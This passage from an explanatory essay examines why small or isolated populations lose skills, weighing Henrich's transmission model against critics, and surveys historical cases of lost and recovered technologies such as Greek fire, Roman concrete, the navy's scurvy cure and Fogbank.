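2. Learners lose some of that lead. The most common loss is *a*, but the long upper tail makes the average loss a little smaller, at *a* − 0.577*b*.
3. The change in average skill is the expert's lead minus the average loss.

change in average skill = *b* ln *N* − (*a* − 0.577*b*) = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

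Skill improves if this is positive and deteriorates if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives a critical number of learners, e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577), which depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. A higher ratio means a harder skill:

| *a*/*b* | Chance that one learner surpasses the expert | Critical number of learners |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 620 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 |

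Each step up in difficulty multiplies the critical population size by about 2.7. A population exactly at the critical size produces someone who surpasses the old expert in about 43% of generations, and occasional large improvements offset the losses in between. Variation among learners helps because when people make very different guesses about what the expert is doing, more of the guesses are terrible but the best one is better, and the next generation copies the best one.

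Suppose the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000. For a skill with a ratio of 7, average skill still rises, but by 0.5*b* a generation instead of 1.9*b*. For a skill with a ratio of 8, a gain of 0.9*b* becomes a loss of 0.5*b*. People therefore go on improving their easier tools while they lose the harder ones. Henrich expects the decline to stop once people fall back on techniques simple enough for a population of their size.

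Unlike Kremer's model, this one gives rapidly diminishing returns to population. Doubling the number of learners adds about 0.7*b* to the change in skill, whether from 500 to 1,000 or from 50 million to 100 million. Population size can determine whether a small society keeps a skill, but it matters much less for populations far above the threshold.

Henrich's model also suggests that rediscovery may not be enough to restore a lost technology. He argues that clever individuals may reinvent a technique repeatedly, but it will not last if their neighbours copy it badly and too few of them try to learn it. Archaeologists might never find a trace of these reinventions.

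Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a real prehistoric skill, though Henrich hoped that people who reconstruct ancient tools might estimate them. *N* is also hard to measure because it is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be far larger than one band but far smaller than a continent's population.

### What happened in Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea flooded the land bridge and left a strait 200 km wide. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, they found about 4,000 people with a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, sewn bark canoes and many-pronged fishing spears.

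Henrich starts from the 4,000 people, leaves out children and older adults, and assumes that men and women learned different crafts. This gives him about 800 learners for a given skill. By his formula, a group of that size can sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 7.3.

Some of the archaeological record looks like gradual loss. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool about 7,000 years ago and fifteen 3,000 years later. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Fish seems to have supplied around a fifth of the meat Tasmanians ate until about 5,000 years ago, but fish bones vanish from the record by 3,800 years ago. Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Meanwhile, stone tools became smaller and finer, and their makers used stone from more distant places. The model predicts this combination of gains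 in some skills and losses in others.

Other archaeologists have proposed that Tasmanians gave these things up because they no longer needed them. Perhaps grease and ochre kept people warmer than wet clothing, or seals and seabirds made fishing not worth the trouble. Henrich objects that each explanation covers only one item, and that people in similar places chose differently. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, also lived on a cold coast and hunted seals and birds, but they fished with nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison is useful, but Tierra del Fuego is about ten degrees of latitude closer to the pole than Tasmania, so good equipment may have been worth more effort there.

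Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, raise a more damaging objection. Bone points are the only type of artefact that we know the Tasmanians stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After they stopped, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. They also passed on long songs and creation stories. If the island had too few learners to preserve the hardest skills, the Tasmanians should have stopped making canoes before they stopped making bone points.

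Henrich's best answer is that some of the bone tools were probably used to make warm clothing, so the lost skill may have been tailoring, which is harder than sharpening a bone. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, mainly comparisons with the mainland and wear marks on other ancient tools. It is also uncertain whether Tasmanians once fished, because the fish bones might have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop. He adds that even if Tasmanians never fished, we would still need to explain why they didn't, when people on the mainland fished in several ways.

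Kremer's model predicts that a small, isolated population like Tasmania's would fail to invent some technologies, even if it forgot nothing. Much of the gap between Tasmania's 24 items and the mainland's several hundred could have arisen because the far more numerous mainlanders kept inventing after the strait flooded. Loss can be shown only by evidence that people had a skill and then gave it up. Tasmania is therefore decent evidence that small, isolated populations end up with few tools, but much weaker evidence that they forget how to make them.

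### The Polar Inuit

The loss is less doubtful among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who numbered perhaps a few hundred in the nineteenth century. Their ancestors had kayaks and bows, but by the middle of the century they had neither, so they could hardly hunt caribou and could not follow seals into open water. The usual account is that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. In the early 1860s, Inuit migrants from Baffin Island reached them and taught them the skills again.

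The Polar Inuit lacked the tacit knowledge to make kayaks and bows, and they got it back from people who still had it. They adopted both quickly, which suggests that they had wanted them all along. They knew what a kayak was for, and surely some of them tried to build one. They may have given up kayaks because the sea was frozen for too much of the year, and taken them up again when conditions improved, but that wouldn't explain the bows as easily.

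In Henrich's model, skills erode over many generations as each learner falls a little short, but an epidemic can kill all the experts in a season. The remedy in both cases is contact with more people. Kremer describes something similar in ancient Britain, which fell behind the continent after the sea cut it off. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

### Fishing tackle and computer games

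Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They used descriptions from around the time of early European contact to count each society's tools for fishing and gathering shellfish, and the working parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Across the sample, larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71.

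Islands suit this test well because all ten societies lived off the same ocean, which limits differences in environment, and because Kline and Boyd could judge how much contact each society had with others. Earlier comparisons on continents found no effect of population size, but they lacked data on contact. However, ten societies are a small sample, and Hawaii had far more people than any of the others. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five or six times as many kinds of tool, which fits Henrich's diminishing returns better than a proportional increase.

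We cannot tell from the result whether large populations invent more or lose less. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) lists both mechanisms, since a larger group contains more innovators and more people who know each tool. Vaesen and colleagues add a third possibility, that large societies tend to have specialists, who get better at their craft because they practise it all day. A village with a blacksmith may have better iron tools than one where everyone does a bit of everything, even though apprentices there have fewer people to copy.

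The pattern also appears beyond islands. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports that across 40 small-scale farming or herding societies, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. The risk of food shortages explained none of the remaining variation. But Mark Collard and colleagues found no such relationship between population size and toolkits among 34 hunter-gatherer societies, the kind of society Henrich's model was meant to explain.

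An experiment can separate invention from loss more cleanly. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier had male students play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that 366 students took part. Each group first saw how to draw a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. The players then drew their own versions, and could copy one another's and try to improve on them. Larger groups improved the tools more often, let them deteriorate less and were more likely to keep making both kinds. Good designs spread quickly because players copied whatever worked best, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*.

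Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that one can analyse such data at more than one level, and that the right level depends on the question. The best of sixteen drawings will usually beat the best of two even if nobody has learned anything, so a group's best drawing is an unfair measure of how well its members learn. But it does show what the next generation has available to copy, which is what matters in Henrich's model. The experiment supports the model on that point, though a short drawing game is weak evidence of how people learn a craft over years.

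A later experiment with paper planes gave a less favourable result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), successive generations of participants could study the planes of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances improved only when participants had a single predecessor to learn from. Those with more predecessors had better planes available, but they seem to have had too much to remember and copied less selectively. Henrich assumes that everyone can find the best person and concentrate on learning from them, but the experiment suggests that this gets harder as the number of candidates grows.

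### Whom people copy

Vaesen and colleagues think this assumption fails for real foragers too. In simulations, skill is not linked to population size when learners copy whatever most people do, and it is linked only within a certain range of sizes when they copy someone at random. Many ethnographic studies find that children in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents, in which case population size may hardly matter.

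Henrich anticipated part of this. He lets a fraction *q* of learners copy the best person while the rest copy their parents, and finds that skill changes only *q* times as fast but the critical population stays the same. But his formula also multiplies the copying loss by *q*, which amounts to assuming that children copy their parents with no average loss. If parents are as hard to copy as experts, the critical population rises by up to a factor of 1/*q*. With four in five learners copying their parents, a society might need up to five times as many people, and if all learners copy their parents, population size no longer matters. Estimates of how much children learn from parents range from about 5% to 80%, so this remains a serious gap in the case for the model.

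This criticism does not refute the model, though. Krist Vaesen himself had earlier tested it under more cautious assumptions in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), and concluded that it "largely withstands" them. He was much more critical of a related model by Adam Powell and colleagues, which attributes the spread of modern human behaviour to denser populations.

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a population that gets worse at a skill must settle for a simpler one. Suppose a village that catches 100 fish a day with nets loses some of its people to disease and now catches 90. The survivors might switch to fishing with lines, as Henrich supposes. But they have fewer people to feed, so they might also carry on as before, trade for food or spend more time practising. This objection is reasonable for mild losses, but weaker for skills like kayak-building, where a slightly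 worse copy may sink.

Their main empirical argument is a count of eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Only two supported an effect of population size, Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 food-producing societies. In four of the others, toolkits were related only to environmental risk.

### Risk and contact

The anthropologist Dwight Read is the chief advocate of that alternative. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, he argues that neither the Tasmanian nor the Oceanic data support Henrich. On his account, people build more complicated tools where the consequences of failure are worse. A hunter who depends on a few seals to survive the winter has good reason to add a detachable head and a line to a harpoon, because the extra parts make a seal less likely to escape. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020)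 adds that the population model works only with implausibly high levels of skill, and claims that all the data on hunter-gatherer tools favour the risk explanation.

Arctic peoples are Read's best evidence. They lived in small groups, yet in the comparison of 23 foraging societies that Henrich cites, they had on average the most complicated food-getting tools. Henrich relies on two other results from the same comparison. The Tasmanians and the Tiwi tied for last, and the Tasmanians scored less than half as high as any other society in a temperate climate. The Tiwi numbered about 5,500 and lived on two islands 50 km off northern Australia, with little contact with the mainland. But their islands are tropical, and Read would expect simple tools there anyway, so their low score fits both explanations.

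The Polar Inuit are harder for Read to explain. They lost bows and kayaks in one of the riskiest environments on earth, where, if he is right, they had every reason to keep them. It seems likely that risk affects which tools are worth having, while the number of skilled people limits which tools a society can keep. Vaesen and colleagues reject the population explanation, but they also doubt that risk is a universal explanation, since some studies have found no effect of risk.

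Henrich and several colleagues replied to Vaesen and colleagues later in 2016. They criticised the population estimates in several of the negative studies and complained that their critics had ignored research linking population size to rates of innovation and to the complexity of languages. The criticism of the population estimates has some merit, because the model depends on the size of the whole network, and an Arctic band of fifty people that meets other bands every summer may belong to a network of thousands. But if defenders can enlarge the network after every failed test, the model is impossible to refute. The Oceanic study is persuasive partly because Kline and Boyd assessed contact separately.

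Work from 2025 has not settled the matter. *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations* cites simulations and experiments in which larger populations both preserved more culture and innovated more. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that cultural complexity often rises with the logarithm of population, but that music and languages don't clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and that large groups are sometimes less innovative than small ones. It also cites theoretical work in which connections between people matter more than their number. Henrich's model already implies a simple version of this, since two populations that never meet cannot learn from each other's experts.

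### The same process in large and small populations

The two models are easy to combine. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, argue that small societies invent little and lose complex technology by chance or poor copying, while in large ones population and technology can drive each other upwards. To put this in Kremer's terms, one can subtract a constant loss rate *d*, as in the account of technology as discoveries minus losses:

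growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p* − *d*

Technology now advances only if population exceeds *d*/*g*. Above that size, better technology feeds more people, who have more ideas. Below it, technology declines, the land supports fewer people and discoveries become even rarer.

Kremer's regional figures, with land's share at a third, imply that discoveries improved technology by roughly 0.003% a year in the Old World of 10,000 BC, which had about 2.6 million people. In Tasmania, which had about 2,000, the figure is roughly 0.000002%. If people everywhere forgot 0.0001% of what they knew each year, discoveries in the Old World would exceed losses by almost thirty to one, and a historian would have little reason to notice the losses. In Tasmania, losses would exceed discoveries by more than forty to one. Progress would therefore look automatic in the Old World but would have stopped in Tasmania, even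 though people in both places were equally inventive and equally forgetful.

Even so, at this rate Tasmania would lose only about 1% of its technology in 10,000 years, so a uniform loss rate is a poor explanation for the disappearance of whole tools. Henrich's model explains it better because its losses fall on the hardest skills. An occasional disaster like the Polar Inuit epidemic would also explain it better.

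The relevant population is the group of people who can learn from one another. A small island that trades with a continent can draw on the continent's experts, while a large country whose regions have no contact may be no better off than a set of islands. Even in a large country, some skills have few learners. If only fifty people practise a craft, Henrich's formula implies that they can sustain it only if its ratio of *a* to *b* is below about 4.5, regardless of the country's total population.

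Better transmission can make up for a smaller population. If good teaching or a clear manual lowers a skill's ratio from 8 to 7, the number of learners needed to keep the skill falls from about 1,670 to about 620.

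## How technologies are lost, and how often

The Tasmanians and the Polar Inuit had small populations and no writing. Large literate societies have more experts and can keep records, so they should lose far fewer technologies. People who have searched history for technologies these societies lost disagree about how many there are, partly because they disagree about what counts as a loss.

### What people can lose

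Maas, in *Technically Lost*, distinguishes five things that can go missing, separately or together:

| What is missing | Example |
|---|---|
| Every original object | No ancient Athenian trireme survives, though modern builders have reconstructed one |
| Awareness that the technology existed | Middle Eastern printers used cast tin plates from the ninth century to the fourteenth, and historians found out only recently |
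| The design or recipe | Nobody knows the formula for Greek fire, a Byzantine incendiary weapon |
| The function or meaning of surviving objects | Nobody knows what the Romans did with their small, hollow metal dodecahedra |
| The ability to produce it | NASA has the drawings for the main engines of its Saturn V Moon rocket but couldn't simply build more |

Losing existing objects does little harm if people can still make new ones, but losing the ability to make them can be nearly as bad as losing the design, even if the drawings survive.

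The writer Samo Burja classifies bodies of knowledge by how well people have passed them on. A tradition is living if its heirs understand it, dead if they have only its outward forms, such as texts and rituals, and lost if it has no heirs. His example of a dead tradition is scholars who can recite Aristotle but can't argue as he did. He thinks traditions usually end up dead or lost, because experts never put much of what they know into words. For example, a craftsman may write down every cut needed to make a toy horse but not how hard he presses.

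Burja may be right about this, but he gives examples rather than a count. People also sometimes revive dead traditions. Enthusiasts have reconstructed fifteenth-century European sword-fighting from old manuals, and they spar to find out what works. It is hard to say whether they fight as the manuals' writers did, because nobody trained in the original tradition is alive to correct them.

### Has any technology gone extinct?

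In 2011 Kevin Kelly claimed on American public radio that no "species of technology" had ever gone globally extinct. According to KUNC's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011), the journalist Robert Krulwich expected to refute him within half an hour. Krulwich tried carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars, Palaeolithic hammers and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 mail-order catalogue, and found that people still made all of them. Listeners then sent in suggestions, and he put three of the best to Kelly: the Roman corvus, a spiked bridge that sailors dropped onto enemy ships; the ferrite memory cores in early jukeboxes and computers; and radium suppositories. Krulwich conceded after Kelly, by his own account in *Technologies Don’t Go Extinct*, answered with gangplanks, ferrite cores for other uses and modern devices for rectal radiotherapy.

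Kelly admits that this may be "a game of semantics". If a gangplank counts as a corvus, a technology survives whenever anything serves roughly the same purpose, and hardly anything could go extinct. The catalogue is also a poor sample, because a company that sold tools by post across the United States stocked things that were already useful, widespread and in print. More importantly, Kelly asks whether anyone makes a thing today, not whether people have made it continuously, so a technique that everyone forgot for a thousand years and then reinvented passes his test.

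Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who built the chart of technologies that includes the hourglass, went through nearly every commonly cited case and also concluded that loss is rare. Many of the cases turn out not to be lost technologies. Archimedes almost certainly didn't burn Roman ships with mirrors, and the Inca masons who fitted stones together so closely were probably just very good at cutting stone. Several of the real losses involve a secret or a lone inventor. Girolamo Segato, an Italian Egyptologist, found a way to turn corpses into something like stone while preserving their shape and elasticity, then destroyed his notes and died in his forties. Fortier-Dubois thinks useful technologies survive because people document them or can work backwards from an example. He says that when one does disappear, it is usually because nobody cares enough to recover it.

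This is probably true of Segato's corpses, but it doesn't fit the Polar Inuit, who took up the kayak again as soon as someone could show them how to make one. People can want a technique badly and still not know how to get it back. Fortier-Dubois does restrict his claim to large, inventive societies and accepts that small, isolated ones forget.

Maas grades losses on a scale that runs from technologies that never existed, through obsolete ones that people could easily make again, to ones that nobody remembers. He lists only one technology that people lost and never recovered or equalled, an early electronic music machine called the Electronium, though elsewhere he gives Segato's method as another example. In about half a dozen other cases, including Greek fire and an ancient Greek repeating catapult, the original method is unknown, but later technology works as well or better. He lists many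 more technologies that people lost and eventually recovered, many of them after centuries.

All three men therefore agree that people very rarely lose a useful technology for good. They disagree about how much a temporary loss matters, and the famous cases are more informative about that than the totals.

### Greek fire and Roman concrete

Greek fire was a liquid that the Byzantines sprayed at enemy ships from about 672. It clung to whatever it hit and burned on water. Krzyzanowski (2025), in *What We Choose to Remember*, blames its loss on how the Byzantines kept it secret. The people who prepared the liquid didn't know how to use the projectors, and the engineers who built the projectors didn't know the formula. This separation worked well against foreigners. In 812 the Bulgars captured 36 projectors and a stock of the liquid but seem never to have used them. But it also meant nobody could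 teach the whole system to a successor, and Greek fire disappears from accounts of battles by the early thirteenth century.

Secrecy may not fully explain the loss of Greek fire. Many historians think its main ingredient was crude oil from around the Black Sea, where Byzantine power declined, so the Byzantines could have run out of oil while they still had people who knew how to make the weapon. We will probably never learn the exact formula, but nobody needs it now because armies have had effective flamethrowers since the First World War.

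Roman builders mixed lime, volcanic ash and rubble into a concrete that could set under water. The Pantheon in Rome still has the largest unreinforced concrete dome in the world. After the empire fell, Western Europeans largely stopped building this way, and the huge projects that had paid for it ended. Engineers didn't routinely make comparable concrete again until the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Written instructions survived, however. The Roman architect Vitruvius gave the ingredients and their proportions, and medieval scribes copied his book. This counts against Krzyzanowski's claim that the Romans either never recorded the precise recipe or that the records perished.

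Vitruvius may not have described the method that many builders used, though. Roman concrete contains small white lumps of lime, which researchers used to attribute to careless mixing. In 2023 Admir Masic of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues analysed samples from an ancient wall at Privernum, south of Rome. They concluded that the builders had added quicklime, which heats the mixture as it reacts with water, whereas Vitruvius told builders to soak the lime first.

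This "hot mixing" leaves lumps in the concrete. When water enters a crack, it dissolves calcium from the lumps, and the calcium forms new mineral that fills the crack. The team made concrete with and without quicklime, cracked both and ran water through the cracks. The concrete with quicklime sealed itself within weeks, while the other kept leaking.

Old walls are only indirect evidence of how people built them. Better evidence came in 2025 from Pompeii, where the eruption of AD 79 interrupted some building work. Masic and his colleagues found quicklime there that workers had mixed with volcanic ash but not yet with water. The builders at that site therefore very likely used hot mixing, although builders elsewhere may have worked differently.

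Today's engineers know how to make very durable concrete but usually choose something cheaper, and the Roman buildings we admire are only the ones that didn't fall down. Still, the Roman method was lost for more than a thousand years, even though the region was full of Roman buildings and its libraries held a book on the subject.

### Wootz steel and the Antikythera mechanism

Wootz was a high-carbon steel that Indian smiths made in crucibles. Swordsmiths in Damascus and elsewhere forged it into blades with a wavy surface pattern. Production declined in the nineteenth century and had stopped by the early twentieth. Maas says nobody can yet reproduce the steel reliably, while Fortier-Dubois considers the problem solved.

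In the 1990s the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray made blades that convincingly reproduced the patterns of Damascus steel, and found that the patterns depended on tiny traces of elements such as vanadium. They suggested that the technique was lost when the ore with the right impurities ran out. If so, smiths could have done exactly what their teachers did and still failed to produce the patterns, with no way of finding out why. Other proposed causes include broken trade routes and British policy in India, and several causes may have combined.

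The Antikythera mechanism is a bronze device that divers recovered in 1901 from an ancient Greek shipwreck. The surviving fragments contain 30 gears, which drove pointers that showed the positions of the sun and moon and predicted eclipses. Historians know of no geared device as intricate until the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe, well over a thousand years later. Simpler gearing survived, though. A Byzantine sundial from around AD 500 has a geared calendar, and the scholar al-Biruni described a similar device about five centuries later.

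Fortier-Dubois doesn't count the Antikythera mechanism as a lost technology because he thinks we could easily replicate such a device if we knew what it was for. People have built many replicas, including one in Lego, but only after clockmakers had redeveloped the precision gearing that a craftsman in the year 900 lacked.

### The naval cure for scurvy

Scurvy is a clearer case, because the people who lost the cure had good reason to keep it. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sick sailors, two men per treatment, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered within about a week. By 1799 the Royal Navy was routinely issuing lemon juice, and scurvy became rare on its ships.

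Around 1860 the Royal Navy switched from lemon juice to lime juice from the West Indies, which contained much less vitamin C, and processing destroyed much of that. Steamships had shortened most voyages by then, so hardly anyone noticed. Scurvy later returned on polar expeditions, even among some crews who had been drinking their lime juice. Many doctors concluded that citrus had never prevented the disease and blamed tainted tinned meat. Researchers established again in the early 1900s that fresh food prevents scurvy, and chemists identified vitamin C around 1930.

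The citrus ration had become a dead tradition in Burja's sense. The navy kept it, but nobody knew which property of the juice mattered, so nobody saw that limes were a poor substitute for lemons. Lind's book was available throughout, but it couldn't have helped them see this, because Lind didn't know about vitamins either. For about half a century, the most powerful navy in the world no longer knew how to prevent scurvy, which had killed enormous numbers of its sailors.

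### When the drawings survive

Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V off the ground. NASA kept the design documents, but when its engineers investigated reviving the F-1 around 2013, they found that much was missing from them. Workers had built each engine by hand, and each had its own undocumented quirks. The original designers had built, tested and altered parts until they were good enough, without fully understanding the results. They never fully explained the engine's unstable thrust, for example. The later engineers therefore had to take an old engine apart and scan it, and at least one bolt needed a special tool. Burja adds in *Intellectual dark matter* that the thousands of subcontractors who made the parts are gone, and that new suppliers wouldn't build to the same tolerances.

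Maas overstates what NASA did in saying that it had to re-engineer the F-1 almost entirely. NASA never built a complete new engine. Its engineers refurbished and test-fired the gas generator, which powers the fuel pumps. People also often overstate the loss itself. The Soviet RD-170 engine produced more thrust than the F-1 in the 1980s, so rocket engineers as a group had lost one engine but not the ability to launch heavy rockets.

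Fogbank is a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, says the decision to stop making Fogbank and dismantle the factory dates from the early 1990s. In 2000 officials decided to make more for an overhaul of the W76, a submarine warhead. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that most of the original staff were no longer available, so their successors reconstructed the process from historical records. By March 2007 they had a tentative process, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, but the material had problems in its final tests. The agency made Fogbank a top priority that September, and the next attempt also failed. GAO, the US government's auditor, found that the agency spent $69 million on the problem and that the first overhauled warhead came a year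 late.

A 2009 article in a Los Alamos weapons journal explained that one of the original ingredients of Fogbank had contained an impurity, which the modern process removed. Fogbank needed the impurity, but its original makers hadn't known this, so they had no reason to record it. The wootz smiths may have failed for much the same reason, centuries after their craft began, and they had no laboratory in which to find the cause.

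GAO said that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", but NNSA denied having forgotten anything and said it had only had to restart a difficult process after experienced staff retired (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). Both accounts came from people with interests in the matter, and so did the outside commentary. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, complains in *Curating the Stockpile* that supporters of new warhead designs used the episode to argue for building them. GAO's wording seems fair, because NNSA couldn't produce Fogbank for several years even though it had kept most of the recipe.

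More thorough records can be more useful. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made plutonium cores for American weapons from 1952 to 1989, and its staff documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says these records help its staff make better decisions today. But the laboratory reports that after the plant closed, people boxed up the records, sent them to a vault and nearly forgot them.

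Maas finds that modern losses tend to involve secrecy, trial-and-error design, custom parts or tacit skill, and a break in production. Fogbank had nearly all of these. He thinks know-how can atrophy in little more than a decade after a production line closes.

### Could people uninvent nuclear weapons?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, in an "important (though qualified) sense". Many people think this is impossible because the knowledge will always exist. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But they argue that building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which dies with its holders if they train no successors. After a long enough break, anyone who wanted nuclear weapons would have to go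 through something like the original process of invention.

Part of the evidence comes from the wartime Manhattan Project, where physicists expected the bomb's design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the work would be too simple. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

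The attempts to copy the bomb are stronger evidence. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. The Soviets had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave the project top priority, yet they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it. In their newspaper summary of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi add that American designers insisted in interviews that computer programs of up to a million lines couldn't replace their judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

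The Soviet comparison is weaker than it looks because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, much of the effort went into producing plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. There is also evidence that people can recover a good deal from documents alone. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they had a credible design within about three years. However, they didn't have to build it, which is where tacit skill matters most. A future bomb-maker would also know from the start that a bomb can work.

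MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. A long break would mainly take away the ability to make sophisticated, dependable warheads. Losing that ability matters for disarmament because it would give other countries more time to notice rearmament and respond. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, therefore treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of permanently dismantling a weapons programme, along with changes to its materials and institutions.

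The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that US nuclear weapons laboratories were compiling an archive of their know-how, because scientists at Los Alamos feared that without it the country would be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years. Three decades later the country still maintains them, perhaps because the archive helped or because the scientists exaggerated the danger.

### Forgetting in an aircraft factory

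Few people have measured how quickly tacit knowledge fades. The economist Lanier Benkard did so in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), using data on the labour that went into each Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Aircraft workers get faster with practice, so each plane should take less labour than the one before. The TriStar followed this pattern at first, but production slumped in the mid-1970s, and later planes took more labour than some earlier ones.

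Benkard explained this by letting experience decay. His estimate of the decay implies roughly the following:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

A loss of 4% a month comes to about 39% a year. If production stopped, the factory would lose half its experience in 17 months. If it kept building three planes a month, its experience would level off at 75 planes' worth, however many it had built in total, because 4% of 75 is three. At that level, practice adds experience as fast as it is lost, just as discoveries can balance the loss of technologies.

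Lockheed also brought in a new version of the TriStar during these years, and some experience with the old one wouldn't have carried over. Benkard allowed for this and still found forgetting. His estimate of 39% a year covers one product at one company, so it shouldn't be applied to technology in general. Lockheed also lost only efficiency and could still build TriStars. But laid-off workers take what they have learned with them, and Lockheed lost skill quickly when it built fewer planes, even though it had the drawings and a working factory throughout.

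### Losses that left no trace

The main objection to a short list of lost technologies is that it can include only losses that somebody noticed. Maas calls the rest "dark matter" losses. We know how sophisticated Greek gearing was because divers happened to find one shipwreck. Ancient authors had mentioned devices that showed the movements of the heavens, but without the wreck we could easily dismiss their accounts as exaggeration. Techniques that used wood, cloth or chemicals leave even less behind.

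Written records preserve techniques less reliably than one might hope. Perhaps 98% or 99% of ancient Greek and Roman literature has disappeared. If each technique had been recorded in only one text, and those texts had survived at the average rate, we would know of only one technique in every 50 to 100.

Defenders of low counts can reply that useful techniques spread beyond one text or workshop. Suppose each workshop that knows a technique has a 90% chance of failing to pass it on over some long period, independently of the others. A technique known to one workshop has a 10% chance of surviving. With ten workshops the chance is 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. This is a good reason to think most of the untraceable losses were of techniques that were secret, local or not very useful. It also explains why so many of Fortier-Dubois's examples involve secrets and lone inventors, which keep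 the number of workshops close to one.

The calculation is wrong when workshops fail at the same time. Builders all over the Roman empire used concrete, but they lost their customers at about the same time. The navy's ships all received the same lime juice because one institution bought it. Printing with tin plates seems to have been a whole industry, yet it vanished so completely that historians had to rediscover its existence.

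Counts of lost technologies can also be too high, because some supposed losses were hoaxes or misreadings. One example is the flexible glass that a Roman inventor is said to have shown the emperor Tiberius. The Baghdad battery, an ancient pot with a copper tube and an iron rod inside, was most likely a container for scrolls. But removing false cases doesn't reveal how many real ones are missing from the list, so the low counts are much better evidence about important, widespread techniques than about techniques in general.

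### How long losses last

Permanent loss would count against recurrence, the claim that people rediscover whatever they lose. There is little evidence of it for anything important. The claim about timing is much more vulnerable, because a delay is enough to refute it. Some of the gaps have been very long:

| Technology | When it lapsed and returned | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale urban sanitation | After the Indus Valley cities; again under the Romans | 2,500 years |
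| Roman-style concrete | After the fall of the western empire; eighteenth century | Over 1,000 years |
| Percussion-fused hand grenades | After 1861; 1905 | 44 years |
| Effective prevention of scurvy in the Royal Navy | About 1860; early 1900s | 40–50 years |
| Fogbank | Early 1990s; 2008 | 15 years |

Maas takes the grenades from the military historian Beatrice Heuser, who argues that people repeatedly forgot technical inventions until the late eighteenth century. Not all of her examples are right. Maas disputes her claim that western Europeans forgot the trebuchet after the Romans, on the grounds that the Byzantines and the Chinese had one kind and Europeans invented another, with a counterweight, during the Dark Ages. The table also mixes technologies that people forgot with ones they had never known about, such as the drains of the Indus Valley in the case of the Romans.

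Still, these gaps are a problem for the strong form of the automatic view. As with Mendel's theory, the first success shows that the prerequisites existed. Either they remained during the gap and the technology still did not promptly reappear, or they disappeared too, and people lost more than one technology.

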